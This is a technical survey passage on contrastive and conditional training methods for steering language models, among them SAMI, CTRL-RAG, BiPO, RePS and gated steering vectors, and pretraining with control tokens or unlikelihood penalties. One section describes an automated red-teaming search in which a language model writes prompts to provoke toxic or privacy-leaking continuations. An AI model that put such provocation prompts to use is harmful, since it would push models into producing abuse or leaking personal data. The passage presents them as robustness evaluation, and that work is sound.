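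The experiment measured only whether responses met their constraints, so it doesn't show whether they became less fluent or, as happened with images, less varied. Training took 34 hours, compared with 26 for DPO and 15 for plain training, and used four times as much memory as plain training. Generation was as fast as before.

Later work on instructions has not always kept the response fixed. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also deletes or reverses constraints, but only to obtain bad responses. Another model answers the altered instructions, and training then compares these answers with a good one under the original instruction, so the contrast is between texts.

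### Swapping principles, documents and personas

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) used sets of written principles as the conditions. For each question, their method, SAMI, draws two sets, for example one requiring harmless answers and one requiring the opposite. The model writes an answer under each set, then scores both answers under both sets. Half of the loss compares the two answers under the same set. The other half compares the same answer under the two sets, which is L_d with the principles as attribute values. Nobody has to judge the answers, because the principles that produced each answer serve as its label.

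GPT-4 judged which answers followed the principles better. After correcting for length, Mistral-7B trained with SAMI won 66% of comparisons with the original model on questions that called for helpfulness and 77% on those that called for harmlessness. Llama-3-70B was trained on 15 principles for summaries, such as writing like a pirate. On five principles not used in training, it won 67% of comparisons when it could reason before writing and 63% when it could not.

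These gains required very little training, with the final Mistral model only six gradient steps away from the original. Longer training could make the model write gibberish, which is an expected risk when the loss has neither a likelihood term nor a reference model. Fränken and colleagues did not test the two halves separately, so their results don't show how much the swapped principles contributed. *ENIGMA* (2025) adds a similar term to reinforcement learning. Scoring every answer under every principle made each step about ten times slower, but reusing the other examples in the batch as negatives reduced the step time to between 1.0 and 1.2 times the original.

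For a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, the condition to swap is the evidence. In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) have the model write an answer using all the documents, then remove the supporting document whose absence lowers the answer's log-likelihood the most. If E is that drop and T is the number of tokens, the reward is E/√T, or zero when E is below a threshold. An answer that the model could have given from memory has a small E, so it receives little or no reward.

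Dividing by √T is a compromise between the summed and averaged likelihoods in the first section. At the same gap per token, an answer ten times as long gets about three times the reward, so useful detail still increases the reward. Because E is a reward for the model's own answers, training can reinforce grounded answers without directly lowering any answer's likelihood under the wrong condition.

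Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way. On a test of whether answers follow the documents rather than the model's memory, training with this reward beat the matching alternatives by more than 3 points in every comparison. On questions that need several documents, it also beat training with a reward for correct answers. But the contrast favors any answer that depends on its source, even when the source is wrong. To avoid such "faithfully wrong" answers, Tan and colleagues multiply this reward by a correctness reward, so a wrong answer earns nothing.

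In personalization, the condition is a user's past writing. *Less Is Personal* (2026) measures the likelihood of a known response with the user's profile in the prompt, then measures it again after replacing one record in the profile with a similar record from another person. If the likelihood does not fall, the original record was useful only as a general example of the task. This comparison is used to select records for the prompt, not to train the generating model. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) also holds a target text fixed and compares the user's history with other people's histories, but uses the pairs to build a steering vector for the user.

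## Steering vectors trained on preferences for hundreds of concepts

A steering vector changes what a model writes by shifting the hidden vectors that summarise the context at each token. The model's own parameters stay frozen. At one chosen layer, the system adds a multiple of the steering vector w to the hidden vector h of every token:

h ← h + α w

The multiplier α is the steering factor. Raising it strengthens the effect, and a negative α should steer the text away from the attribute. For a model with 2 billion parameters, w has about 2,000 numbers, compared with half a million in each of Qian and colleagues' prefixes.

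The simplest way to find w, which involves no training, is to have the model read texts that show the attribute and texts that don't, and take the difference between the average hidden vectors of the two groups. One version uses multiple-choice questions with the answer letter attached. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the hidden vector at the letter was a poor guide to what the model would write. In one question, the user has found buried gold and asks whether to keep it or tell the authorities. Cao and colleagues attached the letter for keeping it, added a vector for seeking wealth, and let Llama-2-7B-chat continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the gold. Cao and colleagues instead trained w on the probabilities of complete answers, using a loss similar to DPO's.

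### How AxBench trains and scores a vector

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests steering on hundreds of concepts. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare three training losses on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The concepts come from automatically generated descriptions of features inside Gemma-2 models, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". There are four sets of 500 concepts, each tied to one layer of a model.

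Each concept has 72 training instructions, each with two answers. For a prompt u, the answer x_c incorporates the concept, and x_0 is a normal answer. When the instruction asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, x_0 lists names, while x_c compares the houses to slot machines and roulette chips. An unsteered model would almost never write an answer like x_c.

Each vector is tested by having the steered model answer ten new instructions at each of 14 steering factors. A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, while an answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so an incoherent answer fails however well it includes the concept. Five of the instructions are used to choose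 the best factor for the concept, and the reported score comes from the other five.

### Three losses for the same vector

The language-modelling loss uses only the steered text. With p_w for the model's probabilities when the vector is active,

L_LM = −log p_w(x_c|u)

BiPO, the method of Cao and colleagues, also uses the neutral text and a reference model, which is simply the same model without the vector. It measures how far the vector has shifted the balance between the two texts:

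D(w) = log [ p_w(x_c|u) / p_ref(x_c|u) ] − log [ p_w(x_0|u) / p_ref(x_0|u) ]

At each training step, BiPO draws a sign d, either +1 or −1, and minimises

L_BiPO = −log σ( d β D(d w) )

With d = +1, this is DPO, except that it trains a vector instead of the model's parameters. With d = −1, training subtracts the vector and treats the neutral text as preferred. While w is close to zero, both signs give the same gradient, so flipping the sign matters only once the vector is large enough for its two directions to have unequal effects. Suppose a large vector makes short texts more likely whether it is added or subtracted, and x_c is the shorter text. That side effect lowers the loss for d = +1 but raises it for d = −1. These changes largely cancel, so BiPO does little to reinforce the side effect.

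Wu and colleagues object to the reference model because it keeps the steered model close to the original, even though steering is meant to produce text that is very unlikely under the original. Suppose, as an invented example, that x_0 has 60 tokens and a log-likelihood of −60 before training, and x_c has 80 tokens and a log-likelihood of −200. With BiPO's β = 0.1, the weight on the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.02 by the time the vector has shifted the difference in log-likelihood by 40 nats toward x_c, even though x_0 is still 100 nats more likely. DPO does not require training to close an initial gap, which is useful when the gap comes from length, but here most of it comes from the concept.

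RePS, short for reference-free preference steering, is Wu and colleagues' alternative. It removes the reference likelihoods from the comparison and divides each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, T_c or T_0:

D⁺ = (b / T_c) log p_w(x_c|u) − (1 / T_0) log p_w(x_0|u)

The weight b is the log-probability of x_0 minus that of x_c under the original model, in nats, with a minimum of 1. RePS thus still uses the original model, but only to set the weight of a steered text.

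The second half of RePS trains suppression. Here the system does not subtract the vector. It removes from h whatever part points in the direction of w, and leaves h alone if that part is zero or negative. With h = (3, 1) and w = (2, 0), removal gives (0, 1), whereas h = (−3, 1) stays as it is. With p_null for the resulting probabilities,

D⁻ = (1 / T_0) log p_null(x_0|u) − (1 / T_c) log p_null(x_c|u)

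L_RePS = −log σ(D⁺) − log σ(D⁻)

The first term of D⁻ has a weight like b, but it is nearly always 1. The neutral text should become less likely when the vector is active and more likely when the vector's direction is missing. RePS therefore contrasts texts and also contrasts two conditions, concept on and concept off. The second contrast is similar to GeDi's contrast between the codes "true sports" and "false sports".

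For the invented pair, b is 140, so D⁺ starts at 140 · (−2.5) + 1.0 = −349 and the logistic function is far from saturation. A training step raises the log-likelihood of x_c with weight 140/80 = 1.75 and lowers that of x_0 with weight 1/60 = 0.017, about a hundred times less. The suppression half adds weights of only about 0.003. If typical pairs resemble this one, RePS is close to a language-modelling loss that gives extra weight to the least likely texts, and the explicit contrast contributes little. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the two losses produce vectors pointing in similar directions. They write that they do not yet fully understand why RePS does better.

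The extra terms make training require more computation. For each pair, L_LM scores one text once, while RePS scores both texts three times: with the vector active, with its direction removed, and under the original model. Because the vector is small, training one concept still takes only five to eight minutes.

### Results on Gemma models from 2B to 27B

Wu and colleagues tried each loss on three kinds of trainable change: a single steering vector, which they call rank-1; LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights; and LoReFT, which applies a trained transformation to the hidden vectors of some prompt tokens. For comparison, they also tried starting the prompt with a written instruction to include the concept. The table gives overall scores. Wu and colleagues tested the two largest models, which belong to the newer Gemma-3 family, on 100 concepts.

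| Method and loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, L_LM | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, L_LM | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
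| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, L_LM | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

With a single vector, RePS beat the language-modelling loss on all six sets. The gain was 0.093 on one 2B set and 0.104 on one 9B set, but only 0.011 at 12B and 0.041 at 27B. Wu and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search for good training settings on the larger models helped every method, narrowing the gap. With LoReFT, RePS scored lower than the language-modelling loss on one 2B set and at 12B. The LoReFT scores at 27B mean little because tuning LoReFT at that size would have taken too many runs.

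The tuning may have slightly favoured RePS. Wu and colleagues chose all training settings using three concepts, which they had picked from a sample of ten because the scores of RePS vectors for those concepts tracked the average well.

Vectors beat prompting on only one of the 2B sets. At 27B, the best vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547. The rise in scores from 9B to 12B does not come from model size alone, since Wu and colleagues also improved the training data for the Gemma-3 models and let them write up to 768 tokens, compared with 128 for Gemma-2. They chose 768 because prompting did best at that length.

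A second test measured suppression. The prompts now asked for the concept, and the concept score was reversed, so leaving the concept out earned 2. The prompting baseline was an instruction to avoid the concept.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, L_LM | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
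| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

RePS did slightly worse than L_LM on all four Gemma-2 sets, even though half of its loss trains suppression and L_LM uses no neutral texts. On the Gemma-3 models, RePS beat L_LM by 0.123 and 0.091. A mismatch between training and testing may have lowered its scores, since training only removed the part of h that pointed along the vector, while the test subtracted a multiple of the vector. Wu and colleagues also tried RePS without the suppression half and rejected it during tuning, but they give no scores for it.

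At very high steering factors, RePS vectors produced strings of broken phrases, while L_LM vectors produced mostly repeated words and punctuation. L_LM vectors were better than RePS vectors at detecting whether a text contained the concept. In GeDi, by contrast, the contrastive term made the models better classifiers.

### Each concept against neutral text

Each of the 500 concepts in a set is a separate aspect with two values, present and absent, and its vector is trained without any text about the other 499. The gain from RePS is therefore no evidence either way on whether a contrast helps to separate many values of one aspect, as it appeared to do for Qian and colleagues' fourteen topics.

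The scoring does not test whether the vectors separate similar concepts either. One of the 2B sets contains both "code-related constructs and functions in programming languages" and "types and declarations in programming code". Two nearly identical vectors could score well on both, because the judge checks only whether the answer contains the concept. To test separation, a judge could pick the intended concept for each steered answer from a list of similar ones. Training could then use answers about those similar concepts as negatives.

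### Why did BiPO score so low?

BiPO's highest score with a vector was 0.217, compared with 0.892 for RePS on the same set. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the reference model, but the steering factor also differed between the methods. For L_LM and RePS on Gemma-2, they drew a new factor between 2 and 20 at every training step, which made training much more stable, while for BiPO they kept the size of the factor at 1.

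Fixing the factor can by itself make a vector perform poorly. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier AxBench results for L_LM with the factor fixed at 1. These vectors scored 0.072 on the 2B set for layer 10 and 0.024 on the 9B set for layer 20, while BiPO scored 0.199 and 0.217. The runs differ in their tuning, so this comparison does not prove that BiPO is the better loss under equal conditions, but it leaves open how much of BiPO's failure comes from the reference model.

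Summing log-likelihoods may also put BiPO at a disadvantage. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) describes a vector trained on tutoring dialogues with a similar loss. At full strength, the vector made the tutor's turns longer, because each additional token of a preferred text can add to the margin. RePS avoids this incentive toward longer text by averaging over tokens.

The kind of attribute may also matter. Bao and colleagues note that broad character traits are easier to steer than specific content. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports using BiPO to make 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. Control was stable for factors between −2 and 2. Such a trait can show in almost any reply, whereas a specific topic such as casinos does not fit naturally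 into an answer about fantasy novels.

Wu and colleagues also cite a Google DeepMind project as evidence that BiPO works less well on large commercial models. Alex Turner, Mark Kurzeja and colleagues trained similar vectors for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, which raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. After an update to the Gemini models, prompting worked much better and the vectors no longer beat it, so the team ended the project. This is stronger evidence that prompting improved than that the vectors got worse.

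### Learning the steering strength as well

Choosing a factor after training takes hundreds of sampled answers for every vector and is unreliable. On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, Bao and colleagues' RePS vectors scored 0.947 with factors chosen on half of the instructions. They would have scored 1.138 with the best factor for all the test instructions.

Bao and colleagues therefore train α together with w. Each training step changes the product α w through the change in α, the change in w and the product of both changes. If one of these is much larger than the others, only α or only w really learns. A common initialization gives each of the n numbers in w a size of about 1/√n, so α has to start at around √n for the product to have a sensible size. The learning rate of α should also grow with √n, while that of w should shrink. Consistent with this analysis, the best vectors in experiments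 came from runs where α started fairly large and learned faster than w.

Their second change is to add the vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. Every later token can attend to these four, so the concept still influences the answer, but the system doesn't directly change the hidden vectors while the model writes.

Each cell in the table gives the overall score for L_LM, then the overall score for a preference loss. The preference loss is RePS in the first row and SimPO, which RePS builds on, in the next two rows. All answers have at most 128 tokens.

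| Steering factor and position | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen after training, every token | 0.663 → 0.756 | 0.788 → 0.892 | 0.798 → 0.947 |
| Learned, every token | 0.736 → 0.769 | 0.821 → 0.886 | 0.919 → 0.982 |
| Learned, four prompt tokens | 0.758 → 0.803 | 0.859 → 0.905 | 1.049 → 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The preference loss outperformed L_LM in all nine comparisons. But learning the factor helped L_LM more, which narrowed the gap from 0.093 to 0.033 on the 2B model, from 0.104 to 0.065 on the 9B model and from 0.149 to 0.063 on Qwen. Part of the original advantage therefore depended on how the experiment handled strength. On the 2B model and Qwen, L_LM also gained more from the two changes together than it would have from a switch to RePS.

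Gaps of this size are close to the noise. Scores vary widely between concepts, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so an average over Qwen's 100 concepts has a standard error of about 0.035. The gap of 0.041 that Wu and colleagues found at 27B, also on 100 concepts, could easily be due to chance. Scores also depend on which instructions are used to choose the factor. When Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS evaluation on the 9B model with different random halves of the instructions, the average over 500 concepts ranged from 0.831 to 0.906. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence for the preference loss than any single gap.

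### What steering costs, and how it compares with prompting

Bao and colleagues also measured how steering affects ordinary tasks by giving the steered models short versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B with learned factors, averaged over 50 concepts. The last column gives AxBench scores on the mathematics prompts, which are about 1,000 tokens long.

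| Method | AxBench score | MMLU | GSM8K | Steering score on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Prompting | 1.060 | 63.8% | 93.4% | 1.47 |
| Every token, L_LM | 0.919 | 41.1% | 6.6% | 0.75 |
| Every token, preference loss | 0.982 | 39.2% | 6.9% | 0.90 |
| Four tokens, L_LM | 1.049 | 58.4% | 78.2% | 1.04 |
| Four tokens, preference loss | 1.102 | 59.2% | 79.2% | 1.08 |

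Adding the vector to every token nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve mathematics problems, whichever loss was used to train the vector. In that setting, the preference loss also lowered MMLU scores more than L_LM did, by 1.9 points on Qwen, 3.7 on the 2B model and 12.9 on the 9B model. When the system added the vector to only four tokens, the two losses harmed performance about equally. Where the system adds the vector therefore affects the model's other abilities far more than whether the vector was trained contrastively.

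On Qwen, the best vector scored 1.102 on AxBench, slightly higher than prompting at 1.060. But on the long prompts, prompting scored 1.47 and the same vector 1.08, and prompting also did less harm to knowledge and mathematics. The 128-token limit may also have lowered prompting's AxBench score, since Wu and colleagues found that longer answers raised its scores. For a single concept, prompting remains the stronger method on the largest models in these tests.

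Good steering vectors can be found without a preference loss or any training on pairs of answers. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's hidden vectors into many separate features without using concept labels, and each feature gives a direction for steering. On the 9B set for layer 20, such features originally scored 0.191, and better selection raised this to 0.546. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) went further with a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling features, and came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA.

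### Steering several attributes at once

Adding two steering vectors at once often fails, because each vector shifts the hidden vectors that the other was meant to work on. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, avoid fixed vectors. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small classifier to recognise all the labels of an aspect from the model's hidden vectors. While the model writes, the system computes the gradient of

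L = −(average classifier score of the wanted labels) + (average classifier score of the labels to avoid)

and moves the hidden vectors a step downhill. The classifier is nonlinear, so the best direction depends on the current hidden vectors and on the combination of labels.

Here the values of an aspect compete with one another, because the classifier's training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label among six conversational tones or ten debating styles. L_d makes the same comparison, but here a separate network computes the posterior. The main baseline subtracts average hidden vectors and also takes its negative examples from the other labels, so the experiment compares two ways of using the contrast but does not test training without it.

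Oozeer and colleagues used another classifier, at the model's last layer, to measure how much steering raised the average probability of the wanted labels. The probabilities of all labels add up to 1, so with three wanted tones the average cannot exceed 1/3. It starts at 1/6 when averaged over all combinations, so the largest possible rise is 0.17. The table averages over three models for tones and two for styles.

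| Labels wanted at once | Tones, average vectors | Tones, K-Steering | Tones, largest possible | Styles, average vectors | Styles, K-Steering | Styles, largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

As labels are added, K-Steering's effect on tones stays between 40% and 47% of the largest possible rise. For styles, it drops from about 62% to 39% with the third label. Average vectors lose much more on tones, ending at 14% of the maximum.

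The measure favours K-Steering because it comes from the same kind of classifier that K-Steering uses to steer. Oozeer and colleagues also had a language model judge the label combinations on which the two methods differed most. The judge chose K-Steering in four of five cases with one label, but chose the average vectors in three of five cases with three labels. When steering was applied at every layer instead of one, neither method was clearly better.

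Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep fixed vectors but let their strength vary. They compute one vector per attribute and layer as a difference of averages. A small trained function, the gate, then sets the factor from the current hidden vector:

α = g · h + c

Training changes only the numbers in g and c. If the model is already writing in Arabic, for example, the Arabic gate can stay low and leave more room for the humour gate.

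The experiments paired nine languages with fourteen behaviours, such as formal, funny or truthful writing, on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Scores are again the harmonic mean of success on each attribute and the relevance of the answer, here on a scale to 100.

| Method | Average over 126 pairs |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
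| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant vectors | 49.6 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |

Unlike the single vectors on AxBench, the jointly trained gates clearly beat prompting, and they did so without a contrastive loss. Gurgurov and colleagues use plain conditional training, in which the gates learn to predict example answers that show both attributes. The only contrast is in the averages that define the vectors. The rise from 64.8 to 82.5 comes from keeping both vectors active during training, so each gate learns to work with the changes the other makes.

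By contrast, joint training of Qian and colleagues' sentiment and topic prefixes beat separate training only with L_d. The data may explain the difference. Each of their texts was labeled for only one aspect, whereas every answer used to train a pair of gates shows both attributes, so maximizing the likelihood of these answers already trains the gates to produce the combination. The drawback is that each new combination needs its own examples and training run.

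The gates also lowered accuracy less than constant vectors did. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant vectors. When three attributes were steered at once, accuracy was 61.2% with gates and 39.2% with constant vectors.

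## Pretraining on scored text, where plain conditional training did better

Plain conditional training also did best in a comparison of models trained from scratch. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary pretraining with five other objectives, including conditional training and unlikelihood. The goal was a model that could learn from web text that includes insults and private details without writing such things itself.

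### Scores, control tokens and penalties

Every model used the 124-million-parameter architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text, or each line if the text was code.

| Task | Training text | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Probability that a sentence is toxic |
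| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character |
| Code style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | Violations of PEP8, Python's style guide, per character |

Conditional training puts a control token before each segment, a good token if the segment's score meets a threshold and a bad token otherwise. The loss is the ordinary L_LM over the whole sequence. The model learns p(x|good) from the good segments and p(x|bad) from the bad ones. To generate text, the system starts with a good token and sets the probability of the bad token to zero. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences without a token, which slightly improved the model's general abilities.

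Keskar and colleagues put CTRL's codes at the start of each document. Korbak and colleagues found that putting a token before every sentence or line worked substantially better. This fits the earlier argument that a label lowers the loss only where the model cannot already infer it from the preceding text. Labeling each sentence creates many more such places.

Unlikelihood training applies the usual likelihood loss to good segments. To every token of a bad segment, it applies the penalty that Welleck and colleagues used for repeated words, weighted by α. It uses no control tokens, so the model learns a single distribution over text, and the penalty changes that distribution directly.

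The other three objectives change how much the model learns from each text. Filtering drops documents with a poor average score and repeats the rest to keep the number of tokens the same. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the log-likelihood of each segment by a factor that grows with the segment's score. In advantage-weighted regression, the factor grows instead with the difference between the score and the model's own estimate of it.

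### The best trade-off

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 texts from each model and rated them with the scorer used in training. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, where it was still falling when training ended.

The main measure of general ability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, which measures how poorly a model predicts text written by the much larger GPT-3. In the toxicity task, conditional training had the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence of the five objectives. In the code style task, filtering left fewer violations than conditional training but raised the divergence more. Conditional training was the only objective that no other objective beat on both measures in the same task.

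They also finetuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives average scores. A model with random starting weights scored 53.4.

| Objective | Treatment of bad text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Predicts it like any other text | 72.1 | 72.1 |
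| Conditional training | Predicts it after a bad token | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Leaves out the worst documents | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Penalizes each token | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of ordinary pretraining on both sets of models, but its texts were somewhat less varied and it did worse on code. In a test of whether generated programs work, only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. Unlikelihood scored lowest on that test.

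Adding the control tokens late worked less well. Korbak and colleagues switched models to conditional training partway through ordinary pretraining. On personal information, where a lower score is better, models scored 0.0013 with control tokens throughout, 0.0018 with them for the last half of the data, and 0.0023 with them for about the last tenth.

### What a bare penalty does to harmless words

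Conditional training marks an abusive comment with a bad token, so the model can still learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from it. Unlikelihood training only teaches the model to avoid the comment, and most of the penalty falls on harmless words, as it probably did in Zheng and colleagues' chatbot. A gradient step lowers the score of each penalized token with a weight of α times its current probability, so the penalty is strongest on the words to which the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the bad sentence is "Go away, you moron", and the model gives "away" a probability of 0.10, "you" 0.20 and "moron" 0.01. With α = 1, the weights on these words are also 0.10, 0.20 and 0.01, and about 97% of their total falls on "away" and "you".

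The threshold, which Korbak and colleagues list as 0.00078 for unlikelihood training on toxicity, makes this worse. If this number is a toxicity probability, as its size suggests, the training penalized even sentences with a 0.1% chance of being toxic, including many that few people would object to.

The GLUE results are consistent with damage of this kind. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the unlikelihood model for toxicity scored 81.9, compared with 89.0 after ordinary pretraining, 88.5 after conditional training, and 79.9 for the model with random starting weights. The penalty therefore removed most of the benefit of pretraining on that task, perhaps because hostile comments and bad reviews share so many words. When the penalty targeted personal information, unlikelihood didn't cause this damage, but it also removed little personal information, so the penalty may have had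 little effect of any kind.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested the penalty on a larger model. They continued pretraining OLMo, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. One version penalized the toxic sentences. Another masked them, so the model read them as context but was not trained to predict them. Wang and colleagues then measured the models' perplexity on unseen, harmless Reddit text.

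| Treatment of toxic sentences | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|
| Left out | 17.19 |
| Ordinary likelihood | 17.41 |
| Masked | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | 17.91 |

On OLMo's usual training text, perplexity differed by no more than 0.01 across the four cases. The penalty hurt the model in the domain that the toxic sentences came from, where harmless text resembles them most. The difference is small, but Wang and colleagues had penalized only sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99. Extending the penalty to sentences that were less clearly toxic made the model slightly worse.

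A penalty does less harm when it applies only to the unwanted tokens. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues taught the model facts about invented authors while discouraging it from writing their names, marking only the name tokens as unwanted. With unlikelihood training, 1.5% of answers contained a name, compared with 4.1% with masking and 34.3% with ordinary training. Fully correct answers made up 22.3%, about the same as with masking. Names and repeated words are easy to mark exactly, but toxicity is not, because a toxicity score covers a whole sentence.

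### Adversarial prompts

Unlikelihood did better than conditional training in one test. Korbak and colleagues had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts meant to provoke bad continuations. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four earlier prompts, favoring the most successful, and it wrote 20 more. Conditional training and filtering resisted these prompts well on all three tasks, but unlikelihood was by far the most robust on toxicity. With the most effective prompt, average toxicity was 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. Unlikelihood also had the advantage on a fixed set of provocative prompts, so the result does not depend on the search.

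A likely reason is that the conditional model can still continue an insult. The system puts a good token before the prompt, but in training a good token almost never preceded an opening such as "You're so stupid, you". Such openings came after bad tokens, and the model learned to continue them in that context. The good token and the opening therefore favor different continuations, and the model sometimes follows the opening. The unlikelihood model never learned to write insulting continuations under any label.

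On personal information, unlikelihood was the least robust of all the objectives, worse even than ordinary pretraining. The reason may be that insults draw on a small vocabulary, so the penalty repeatedly hits the same tokens, whereas a phone number consists of digits that are harmless elsewhere. Making one digit less likely makes the others more likely, and the result is still a phone number. This explanation is a guess, since Korbak and colleagues did not examine which tokens the penalty changed.

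When prompted with a list of made-up email addresses, the conditional model revealed more personal information (0.058) than the ordinary model did with the most effective prompt (0.036). Averaged over all the prompts, however, the conditional model was much safer.

### The missing objective

None of the five objectives compares a sentence's probability under the good and bad conditions. Conditional training raises p(x|bad) for a bad sentence but never computes p(x|good) for it. Unlikelihood lowers the sentence's probability without conditioning on a label, so it can't keep that probability high under the bad condition. L_d would raise p(x|bad) and lower p(x|good), as it did for Qian and colleagues' toxic and non-toxic prefixes.

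L_d should also do far less damage to harmless words than unlikelihood does. In "Go away, you moron", its pushes on words that are equally likely after both control tokens would largely cancel.

Conditional training already makes insults rare after the good token without any such term, because the model sees only good sentences there and learns to assign probability to their words. But the model uses the same parameters after both tokens, so training it to predict an insult after the bad token can make that insult slightly more likely after the good one. The results allow for this possibility. Good sentences had to meet a threshold of 0.00056, while the conditional model's texts averaged 0.0011. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the scorer rated single sentences for the threshold and whole texts for the average.

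L_d might help most with adversarial prompts, as it may have done with the provocative openings in Qian and colleagues' toxicity test. It might also do nothing, given the shared optimum from the first section. Labels near such a low threshold are probably noisy, which the summed form of L_d handles badly, and using L_d would roughly double the compute needed for training. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training beats an unconditional penalty, but their result doesn't show whether a contrast over conditions would improve conditional training.

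### Labeled pretraining since 2023

Later researchers have used control tokens on much larger models while keeping the plain likelihood loss. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate documents for qualities such as expertise and accuracy, then put one of five labels, from low to high, in front of each. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, with labels on only the mathematics and code documents, about 15% of the data. Its average over eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on school mathematics problems from 35.8 to 50.2. In further experiments on partly trained models, the benefit almost vanished when the prompt contained no label, so the models had learned to depend on the label even though the loss had no contrastive term.

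The gains were inconsistent when Cui and colleagues applied the labels to a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. One coding score was 70.0, up from 59.7 with training they considered comparable, while another fell from 60.0 to 55.3.

Labels can also mark what a model should avoid. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scattered a warning tag through the harmful documents in the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. During generation, the system discards the half of the candidate continuations after which the model gives the tag the highest probability. This prediction serves as a classifier, so harmful and harmless text are compared during sampling, as in GeDi. After further training on school mathematics, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% when the tag had appeared only in finetuning. This supports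 Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when used from the start of training.

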